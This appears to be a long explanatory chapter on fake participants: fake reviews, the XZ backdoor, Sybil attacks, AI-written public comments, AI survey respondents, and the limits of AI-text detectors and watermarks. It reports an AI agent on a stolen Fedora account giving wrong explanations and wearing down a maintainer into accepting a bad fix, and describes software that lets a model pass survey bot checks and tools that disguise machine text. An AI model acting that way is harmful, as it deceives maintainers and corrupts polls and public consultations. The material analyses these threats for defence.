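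Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI use without trying to recognise AI writing. They analysed 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and compared reviews from shortly before and after OpenAI released models or cut prices. They expected AI to affect unverified reviews more than verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience.

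In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The change was strongest for businesses with very few or very many reviews. It followed new models rather than price cuts, which makes sense because writing was already cheap.

Lerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that businesses use AI to attack their rivals. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing fake praise. Alternatively, real customers may have used the new models to write complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with. The analysis used the reviews' dates and ratings but not their text, so it is hard to distinguish a rival's attack from a genuine complaint. The effect was small, and it can't be used to work out what share of reviews AI wrote.

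Fake reviews are now illegal in several countries. A US rule has banned them since October 2024, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist. Britain's ban took effect in April 2025, and its competition regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These laws are probably better at deterring businesses from buying praise than at stopping anonymous attacks, because a regulator knows who benefits from suspicious praise, while false complaints may have come from any of dozens of rivals.

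### How Jia Tan earned trust

A genuine track record can still mislead. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils, file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. In February 2024, the same person hid a backdoor in the tools that would have let an attacker run commands on some servers without logging in.

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructs the campaign in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021. The following spring, two strangers complained that Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project, was too slow, and urged him to hand it over. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. The strangers' email addresses have never turned up anywhere else, even in data breaches, so their identities were probably fake. By the end of 2022 Jia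 Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 published new releases.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power. The compromised version had not yet spread widely.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages and found that all the malicious changes dated from 2024, although some earlier activity looks suspicious in hindsight. Most of Jia Tan's other work is still in the program, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025). Anyone reviewing the record in 2023 would have found a competent and helpful contributor.

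That record was good evidence of ability but poor evidence of intentions. A programmer working under their own name would have risked their career by adding a backdoor, but whoever was using the made-up name Jia Tan could abandon it.

Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could make such attacks simpler. A language model can write both the useful code and the strangers' complaints. Jia Tan got direct access to the code 14 months after first contributing, and a language model can't shorten that wait if a project insists on it. But an attacker can maintain twenty identities during the wait as easily as one if software does most of the work. If each identity had an independent 5% chance of gaining control of a project, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time.

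In May 2026, developers of Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, found that an AI agent had been using a contributor's account. The It's FOSS article *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* says the agent closed bug reports with plausible but wrong explanations and submitted an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying until the maintainer accepted the fix. The team later reversed it, but two related changes had already gone out in a release.

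The account's owner said somebody had stolen the login details. The news site LWN reports in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* that Fedora removed the account's group privileges, and that several other projects had also accepted changes from the agent. The developer who reviewed its work on Fedora's bug tracker found nothing clearly malicious.

The agent got code accepted within weeks, although if the owner is right, it began with an account that somebody else had established. Its stream of replies also wore down a busy maintainer, much as the two strangers had pressured Collin. This was not another XZ, but that kind of pressure consists entirely of writing, so applying it now takes almost no effort.

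### Making a good record expensive to fake

Meng and colleagues argue that review sites need reliable purchase verification. Suppose a marketplace accepts reviews only from buyers and takes a 15% commission. A seller who buys a $20 product from itself and pays $4 for postage loses $7 per fake review, or $700 for a hundred. Some of the fake accounts described earlier cost only a cent or two each. A rival posting a hundred complaints must spend about $2,000 on the products, and most of that money goes to the seller under attack. Purchase verification therefore protects better against attacks by rivals than against self-promotion.

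Limiting reviews to verified purchases also excludes some real customers, such as people who received the product as a gift or paid cash in a shop. If the site counts only completed sales, it also excludes people complaining that the seller cancelled their order. And businesses that choose which customers to invite to leave verified reviews can leave out the unhappy ones.

A community can let in a newcomer when an established member vouches for them and would lose something if the newcomer proved to be a cheat. If a member's standing is worth $5,000 to them and a false recommendation has a 40% chance of coming to light, they should refuse any bribe below $2,000. The two strangers who supported Jia Tan had no standing to lose, so their support should have counted for nothing. Collin's support did count, but Jia Tan had deceived him. Vouching can deter members from knowingly helping a cheat,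 but it can't protect them from an impostor who does good work for years.

Vouching also shuts out people who don't know any members, which may include many self-taught programmers and people in countries where the community has few contacts. Heavier penalties make bribery more expensive but also make honest members more reluctant to vouch for anyone they don't know well. A community should limit how many people each member can vouch for, because otherwise one impostor can let in any number of others.

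**Employers and registers.** Newsrooms can contact an expert through an employer or a professional register. In Britain, art therapists must be on a public register to use that title. A fake expert could give a real therapist's name, so the editor should use contact details from the register or the employer's own site. An employer that benefits from the publicity is a poor source. Davincified might well have confirmed that Nicolaou was its expert, so an editor would have done better to ask the university that supposedly awarded the doctorate.

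Many good sources would fail such a check. Freelancers and retired people may have no employer to call, and many kinds of expertise have no register. Calling a whistleblower's employer could get the whistleblower fired. Newsrooms need another way to check these people, such as meeting them or examining documents they could not have made themselves.

An editor can also check a freelance writer by calling a few of the people named in the article, using contact details found independently. That might have exposed Margaux Blanchard, a fake freelancer who used AI to pitch invented stories that *Wired* and *Business Insider* later removed. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% of whom said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette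 released the figure while launching a tool for that purpose. Even a perfect tool for detecting AI use would not show whether a writer exists, because real people use AI and a person can write under a false name.

Software projects can give newcomers more power gradually, which makes an attack take more effort and allows time for circumstances to change. In early 2024, for example, developers of another Linux component were removing the link to XZ that the attack relied on. But Jia Tan waited more than two years, so projects also need limits that apply even to trusted people. Part of the backdoor was in a file that came with the XZ release but was missing from the public code. Automatically building each release from the public code would have blocked that route, however much Collin trusted Jia Tan.

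Long waits discourage honest volunteers who have only a few months to spare. Rules that require a good record, like the one Node.js adopted for vulnerability reports, can turn away a first-time reporter who has found a serious flaw. Projects also need to protect the accounts they already trust. After the XZ attack, Fedora developers discussed making two-factor login mandatory, but two years later it was still only recommended for some of them.

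A project could also require a second person to approve every release. That would suit a large one, but XZ had only one maintainer until Jia Tan arrived.

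## Counting people who comment, sign or answer

The two strangers who pressed Lasse Collin to hand over XZ Utils may have been one person with two email addresses. An agency that receives 20,000 letters about a new rule has the same problem on a larger scale, as do petition sites and polling companies. They all count names and treat the total as the number of people.

A Sybil attack exploits this by creating many false participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described it for networks of computers that rely on each other. Such a network might keep a file on three machines in case one fails or cheats, but the extra copies give no protection if one machine is posing as all three.

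Suppose a computer has to check that ten others are separate machines, and no outside authority can vouch for them. It can only require each one to supply something that a single machine couldn't supply ten times over, such as the solution to a hard puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so an attacker with ten times that machine's power can pass as ten. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and add identities without limit. Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones doesn't help, because the false ones can vouch for each other.

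Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under the unrealistic assumption that participants have roughly equal resources and coordinate their tests. A test that takes substantial resources to pass can limit how many identities an attacker creates, but it can't ensure that each participant has only one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, and that Douceur offers no way for the authority to ensure that each participant gets only one certificate.

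### Different words as a sign of different people

Agencies rarely checked who had written to them, but their staff could recognise a form letter. An organiser with one letter and a list of names could easily send 20,000 copies. Sending 20,000 different letters seemed to require thousands of people who cared enough to write, so varied wording served as a rough substitute for counting them.

Musser's central estimate is that a hired writer would charge 44 cents for a short post, so 20,000 short comments would have cost about $8,800. A model could write them for about $200. The old price would hardly have stopped an industry with millions at stake, but it was more than most local campaigns would pay. Anyone who hired writers also had to trust them to keep quiet.

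The best-known flood of fake comments came before language models could forge them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a repeal campaign funded by broadband companies. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) says that the firms that collected those comments received more than $4 million, or about 47 cents per comment, and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* says a college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments against repeal.

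One person with some software could already produce millions of comments, but making them look like the work of different people was much harder. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found about 1.3 million comments for repeal that followed one template, with synonyms swapped in. Few were identical, but the pattern was obvious once Kao grouped them by meaning. People discovered other fakes when they searched the docket and found comments under their names that they had never written.

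Language models removed the first of these clues several years before ChatGPT. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used the early model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People Weiss asked to tell them from real comments did no better than chance.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

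In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject rules meant to shift the region from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The proposal had attracted more than 20,000 opposing comments, while most items on the district's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, used CiviClick to generate the emails. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform and offers tools for writing custom letters instead of form letters.

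The agency's staff examined the language and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes some crude clues. Several messages seemed to be from different people but came from one CiviClick address. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted.

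The staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials out of five replies establish very little about how many of the 172 comments were fake. The share was under 2% if everyone who didn't reply had really commented, and 99% if none of them had. The agency drew no conclusion. Real supporters may well have ignored an odd email from a government cybersecurity team, and fake comments with nonexistent addresses would also have produced no reply.

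It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign and says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each sender wrote once, about 4% of the people contacted would have had to respond to account for the emails.

The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink has claimed credit, though a consultant has a reason to do so. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge. The margin was two votes, so the emails could have changed the result even if they weren't the main reason for it.

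Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as opponents of air-quality rules told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had sent nothing. That campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The Sierra Club (2026), which supports stricter rules, has publicised these cases and published a call for an investigation. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In all three places, studying the text did not settle whether there had been fraud, and the best evidence came from asking the people named.

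In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the campaign (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote. The agency was considering a secure portal for comments and had set no date for returning to the heater rules.

The legislature acted faster, passing SB 1159 with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the "members of the public" who may take part in government proceedings. It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may use AI for their own comments if they send about as many as a person ordinarily would.

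The ban applies only if somebody used AI. In a case like the South Coast one, where the company denies using it, a prosecutor would first have to prove that somebody did. Someone whose name appears on a stranger's letter suffers the same harm either way, so laws against fraud or identity theft may fit better. SB 1159 also doesn't give agencies a way to find out who sent a comment.

### An AI respondent in an opinion poll

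Polling companies can test the people they count. Many online polls use panels of people who signed up to answer surveys for small payments, and include questions meant to catch bots and people who aren't reading.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that passes these tests. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented person's age, education, income and home state, and keeps a record of that person's earlier answers. It also moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections.

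Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Its answers were also consistent with the people it posed as. When it posed as a parent over 65, for example, it reported spending no time at its children's sports matches, since the children would have grown up. Some checks ask for things that few people can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, so success identifies the respondent as a model. The program declined 97.7% of these requests.

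Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 16 people, so 17 fakes reverse it. But a poll of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points on each candidate's share, so chance alone can easily put the wrong candidate ahead. Fakes do more damage when they appear in many polls, because averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not planted answers. Westwood estimates that fewer than 30 fakes in each of five out of ten polls could make a narrow lead look like a tie. Thirty fakes shift the lead in a poll of 1,500 by about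 two points, so 30 in each of five polls shift the average of all ten by about one point.

404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* puts the cost of each fake response at five cents, so even 52 would cost $2.60. Getting them into the poll costs more, because the company chooses whom to invite. If it draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, a forger needs about 1,060 fake members to expect 17 in the sample. Verifying that many accounts with American phone numbers would cost about $276 at the average price given earlier, which is still cheap if the company checks nothing else.

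Panel companies say they check much more than this. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that Westwood's program only had to complete a survey. On a well-run panel, it would also need a credible history and would have to avoid detection while the company compared its devices and behaviour with those of other members over many surveys. They also object that Westwood has not released the code. One of the five researchers works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their main point is still a good one, because Westwood never tested whether fake members could last on a panel.

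### How many respondents are fake

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, paid for by Prolific, that tried to count automated survey responses. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because chatbots that took the same survey did better than people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detector.

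For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave twelve tests to 211 people in person, to rule out any that real people often fail. Five tests were useful, including one that looks for unnatural typing and two that hide instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The researchers then surveyed between 76 and 205 people on each of seven platforms. They published their materials.

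| Where the respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate is not clearly different from the rate for people tested in person. Verasight says that firms like itself do well because they verify people when they join, limit how many surveys each person can take and never buy respondents from other companies. It has an interest in saying so, but the ranking is consistent with its explanation.

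The table doesn't show how many respondents were AI agents, because a real person who pastes in answers can also fail a check. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. For a pollster, an invented voter is a much bigger problem than a real one who asks a chatbot to tidy up an answer.

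Fake respondents could also be more common than the table suggests, if the best ones passed every test. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what the tests were. They never caught another agent, built by someone who knew the tests, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

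That would make faking answers for money unprofitable, but someone who wants to shift a poll could still get 52 such responses for about $324. The reassuring results are also incomplete, because the researchers tested agents that used an extended version of Westwood's instructions, but not Westwood's own software, which simulates typing.

Suspect answers can already change a survey's result. When Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. Excluding respondents who had failed a test lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average.

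### False majorities and false claims

People also count informally, for instance when they scroll through the replies to a post and conclude that most of their neighbours agree with it. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that this habit makes false consensus more dangerous than any single falsehood. They describe swarms of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities for a long time, remember past conversations and pursue one goal in many voices.

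They reason that people learn what is normal, and partly what is true, from what others seem to believe. A fact-checker can show that a claim is false, but it is much harder to correct the impression that everyone believes it. There may not be a false claim to correct, since a thousand invented people can express an opinion without misstating any fact.

So far, the evidence supports only separate parts of this argument. Psychologists have documented that people follow apparent majorities, and investigators have found AI-made material and networks of fake accounts in recent election campaigns. Large swarms that run themselves and change what a population believes are still a forecast.

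Past campaigns, such as the Iranian group's little-noticed batches of comments, give some reason to doubt the forecast. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its accounts. It found no measurable link between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be more effective because they can hold conversations and learn from the responses, which is plausible but unproven.

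Low reach is much less reassuring when someone formally counts comments, signatures or survey answers. The emails about gas heaters had to reach only 13 board members, and a fake survey respondent doesn't have to reach anyone. The argument about false consensus is therefore strongest for public comments, petitions and polls, even though the article is mostly about social media.

### Choosing whom to ask

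An agency that wants to know what residents think can choose whom to ask instead of counting whoever turns up. In address-based sampling, it writes to addresses drawn at random from a postal list. The postal service acts as the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires, although it certifies homes rather than people. Westwood thinks polls that recruit this way are probably immune to AI respondents.

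Suppose a city has 400,000 homes and writes to 2,000 of them at random. A forger who controls 100 addresses would receive 0.5 letters on average. In an open comment box, the same forger could send 20,000 comments without controlling any address.

Sampling is slow, though, and most people don't answer. If 10% reply, the city hears from 200 households, which may care more about the subject than the rest or have more spare time. The list leaves out people without a fixed address. Someone who gets a letter can still have a chatbot fill in the answers, but only once.

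### Confirming a sample of the names

After comments arrive, the agency can confirm some of them. The South Coast staff contacted 172 people, enough to estimate the share of fakes to within about 7.5 percentage points if everyone had replied, but only five did. At that response rate, getting 100 replies would take about 3,400 emails, and the people who answered might still differ from those who didn't.

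The agency would do better to choose 60 names at random and try hard to reach each one by letter, telephone or a visit. If staff reached 50 and 30 of those denied commenting, between 50% and 67% of the sample would be fake, compared with the range of 2% to 99% in the South Coast case. Sampling error would add about 13 points either way, but the agency would still know it had a serious problem. As with job references, it should find the contact details independently, for instance on the electoral roll.

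Staff should ask whether the person agreed to the comment, not whether they wrote it. Someone who pressed a button on a campaign's website has expressed a real opinion, even if it took ten seconds.

Checking everyone in advance would catch more fakes, but it would also burden every honest commenter. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, suggests asking only for a ZIP code, to protect people's privacy and avoid discouraging them. That might keep out careless outsiders, but a forger can look up a ZIP code in seconds. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is one distinct person, would be much harder to fake.

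### Weighing comments as arguments

An agency can also stop treating comments as votes. US federal agencies have to respond to significant points raised in comments on a proposed rule, but they don't have to follow the majority. If ten thousand letters contain the same argument, that heat pumps cost too much, staff can check it once against prices without knowing who sent it. A Sybil attacker then gains nothing by sending the same argument under more names.

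A forger can respond by having a model write hundreds of different objections, each with figures that the agency's staff have to check, and the staff then run short of time, as curl's maintainers did. Elected officials also have a legitimate interest in how many people object and how strongly. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that the effort of taking part used to give officials some idea of what mattered to the public.

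Some arguments also depend on who makes them. If a landlord writes that the wiring in a 1920s building can't support a heat pump, the agency can ask an electrician whether that is likely, but it still has to check that the landlord and the building exist.

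## Detecting machine-written text

The main proposal for keeping the old checks is to detect machine-written text. An agency with 20,000 comments could run them through software that looks for signs that a language model wrote them, and an employer could do the same with cover letters. If detection worked, a tailored letter would again show effort, and varied wording would again suggest different people. Detection is also cheap. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, put the average fee for the cheapest of three commercial detectors at 2.3 cents per passage, or about $230 for 10,000 submissions.

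There are three methods for detecting machine-written text. Classifiers look for patterns typical of machine writing. Watermark detection looks for hidden patterns that a model's maker puts into its output. Authorship comparison tests a text against other writing by its supposed author.

### What classifiers catch and miss

Developers train a classifier on many human-written and machine-written texts, and it learns which patterns of wording separate the two. Some detectors also measure how predictable the words are. The detector gives each text a score, and the checker flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

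The best commercial classifiers are now very good at telling machine-written text from human writing in ordinary passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known writers and predated ChatGPT, and three leading models wrote the rest.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
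| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, after a plain request | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, when imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, in scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

A detector that raised no false alarms on 495 passages could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, which would wrongly flag about 60 people in every 10,000.

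Other detectors can be useless. Jabarian and Imas tested an older open-source detector that flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written at a mid-range threshold. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that Binoculars, another open detector, flagged almost no AI text at its official threshold.

A checker can measure false alarms by running a detector on files it received before language models were common. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested detectors on 1.3 million English web pages from before 2022. An open version of Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of them, and Binoculars flagged 3.0%. Binoculars did worst on short pages and Pangram on long ones. Pangram also flagged 28.5% of a separate group of bilingual pages. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that classifiers can learn quirks of their training texts, score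 near the top on benchmarks and then fail on new subjects or text from new models, which is a likely reason for such uneven results.

Short texts give a classifier less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed 7% to 20% of AI-written restaurant reviews under 50 words, depending on which model wrote them, and Pangram missed up to 7%. Originality.ai returned no score for some short texts.

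Detectors are less reliable when a model has edited human writing. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had a Gemini model improve the prose of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. The model had reworded sentences as well as fixing the grammar, but people had done all the research and written the first drafts.

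Karr and colleagues then ran all their AI rewrites through a commercial tool that disguises machine writing, and both detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had tried a different disguising tool, and Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any category. A detector's success against one such tool therefore doesn't reliably predict its success against another. Rewording can also hurt honest writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that several detectors flag human text much more often after software has paraphrased it.

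People who write in a second language may face a higher risk of false accusations. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of a set of English essays by Chinese students. That detector is old, but the newer tests don't show whether the problem is gone, because Epoch AI used well-known writers and Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers as a group.

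A checker also has to decide what counts as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most with a model's help, and found that detectors often did well only under particular definitions of AI text. Some detectors can also label a text "mixed". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram labelled very few pre-ChatGPT essays as AI, but false alarms rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, by a great deal in Pangram's case.

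### Watermarks

Watermark detection looks for a deliberate mark instead of guessing from style. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how it works. A model often has several acceptable choices for its next word. A secret key singles out some of them, and the model picks those slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words.

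Watermarks need long passages to be reliable. Suppose favoured words make up 50% of word choices in ordinary text and 60% in marked text. A marked text with 400 choices would contain about 240 favoured words, and only about 1 in 25,000 unmarked texts of that length would have at least that many by chance. With 25 choices, a marked text would contain about 15 favoured words, but about one in five unmarked texts would have 15 or more.

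Watermarking also needs passages in which the model has a real choice of words. Android Authority repeats an example from Anthropic: after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one next word is correct. Computer code often limits the choice in the same way, and Nemecek and colleagues detected watermarked code only slightly better than chance when they tested an open version of the method.

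Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark what their models generate. *Watermarking* (2026) notes that the marks must be robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic does so for Claude models released after the EU deadline.

Most people who check documents can't use these watermarks yet. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported on November 20 that most people had no way to test a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic has opened its detector to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output, and plans to widen access. That doesn't help an employer checking letters from strangers, who may have used any model.

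Even with full access, a missing watermark would be weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The sender may have used a model that doesn't add one, and Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark. Finding a watermark isn't conclusive either. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from a person's text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office using Claude to tidy or translate its own press release. Light proofreading should leave a much weaker watermark, because only the corrections carry it.

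### Comparing a text with a person's known writing

Authorship comparison, which is much older than language models, assumes that each person has fairly stable habits of wording. Mikros, a forensic linguist, gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose other writings shared twelve expressions with the bomber's manifesto, including "at any rate" and "presumably". Many people use each expression, but very few use all twelve.

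A statistical method called Burrows' Delta compares how often people use very common words. If writers use "of" 30 times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a disputed text that uses it 39 times is 1.8 standard deviations above average. A suspect who uses it 40 times (2.0 above) differs from the text by 0.2, while one who uses it 25 times (1.0 below) differs by 2.8. The method averages these differences over many words, and the suspect with the smallest average is the most likely author.

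Language models make this comparison less reliable because they can imitate a writer or remove a writer's personal habits from a text. In the studies Mikros reviews, imitations of particular authors still differed measurably from those authors' own writing, but newer models came closer. Programs that test whether two texts have the same author also became much less accurate when a model had rewritten the text. This research dates from 2025 or earlier, so imitations by today's models may be harder to detect.

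Mikros concludes that AI detectors are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes forensic use, partly because US courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. He advises experts who compare authorship to consider AI involvement as an alternative explanation, report their uncertainty, and validate their methods on the same kind of text as the disputed text.

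Most checkers have nothing to compare the text with. An employer rarely has earlier writing by an applicant, and any samples the applicant supplies may come from the same model as the letter.

### Several detectors at once

Requiring more than one detector to flag a text can reduce false alarms, but it also lets more AI text through. In the study by Visokay and colleagues, the two open detectors made nearly unrelated mistakes on human writing, so both flagged the same page only about 0.3% of the time. On one set of AI texts, each detector caught about 72%, but both flagged only 58%.

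A second detector from the same developer may add little independent evidence. Visokay and colleagues did not count the commercial version of Pangram as a separate reading because its errors were too closely correlated with those of the open version. Detectors from different companies can give different results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. The two detectors' labels differed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI.

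A Canadian team is building a free tool for courts that combines votes from several algorithms to judge whether evidence is AI-generated. It covers evidence in general, including images. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) reports that project co-director Maura Grossman had tried it in two real situations by late October. Both times, the algorithms disagreed too much for the result to be useful.

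Two trials are very few, and the project has another year to run. But more algorithms may not help with a problem Grossman describes, which is that images lose data each time somebody posts or forwards them, and the original may be gone by the time a case reaches court. Grossman no longer expects one tool to be enough, and says a person would still have to testify about how they reached their conclusion.

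### Why most flagged submissions are honest

Detectors test whether AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true, so better ones would not solve the main problem for someone looking for fraud. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are fraudulent. All the fraudsters use AI, and so do 60% of honest senders. The organisation's detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

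| Senders | Submissions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, using AI | 200 | 190 |
| Honest, using AI | 5,880 | 5,586 |
| Honest, not using AI | 3,920 | 39 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **5,815** |

Of the 5,815 flagged submissions, 190 (about 3%) are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all submissions. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 6,080 submissions, and about 3% of them would be fraudulent.

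The share of flagged submissions that are fraudulent depends mostly on how many honest people use AI. It would be 66% if none did and 25% if 5% did. Detection could therefore have been a useful fraud check when AI use was rare, but it becomes less useful as more honest people use AI. At curl, where almost every security report now involves AI, rejecting machine-written reports would mean rejecting nearly all the good ones.

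The flags can even mislead. Suppose the fraudsters disguise their text well enough that the detector catches only 4% of it, while honest senders don't disguise theirs. The detector would then flag 5,633 submissions, of which eight are fraudulent. The 4,367 submissions it passed would include the other 192 frauds, so an unflagged submission would be about 30 times as likely to be fraudulent as a flagged one.

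### Where detection still helps

Detection is more useful where the rules forbid any use of AI, as in some exams, because the machine-written text is itself the offence. In the example, 5,776 of the 5,815 flags correctly identify AI use. But the flags are less reliable where most people obey the rule. If only 200 of 10,000 candidates use AI, the same detector flags 190 of them and 98 innocent people, so about a third of the accusations are false.

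Jabarian and Imas suggest first setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, then finding which detector misses the least AI text at that rate. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of AI passages and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero could meet that limit only by flagging nothing. The researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, so results elsewhere would probably be worse.

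A university should still treat a flag as a reason to look further. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. A polling company can be less careful, because it can drop a doubtful answer without accusing anybody.

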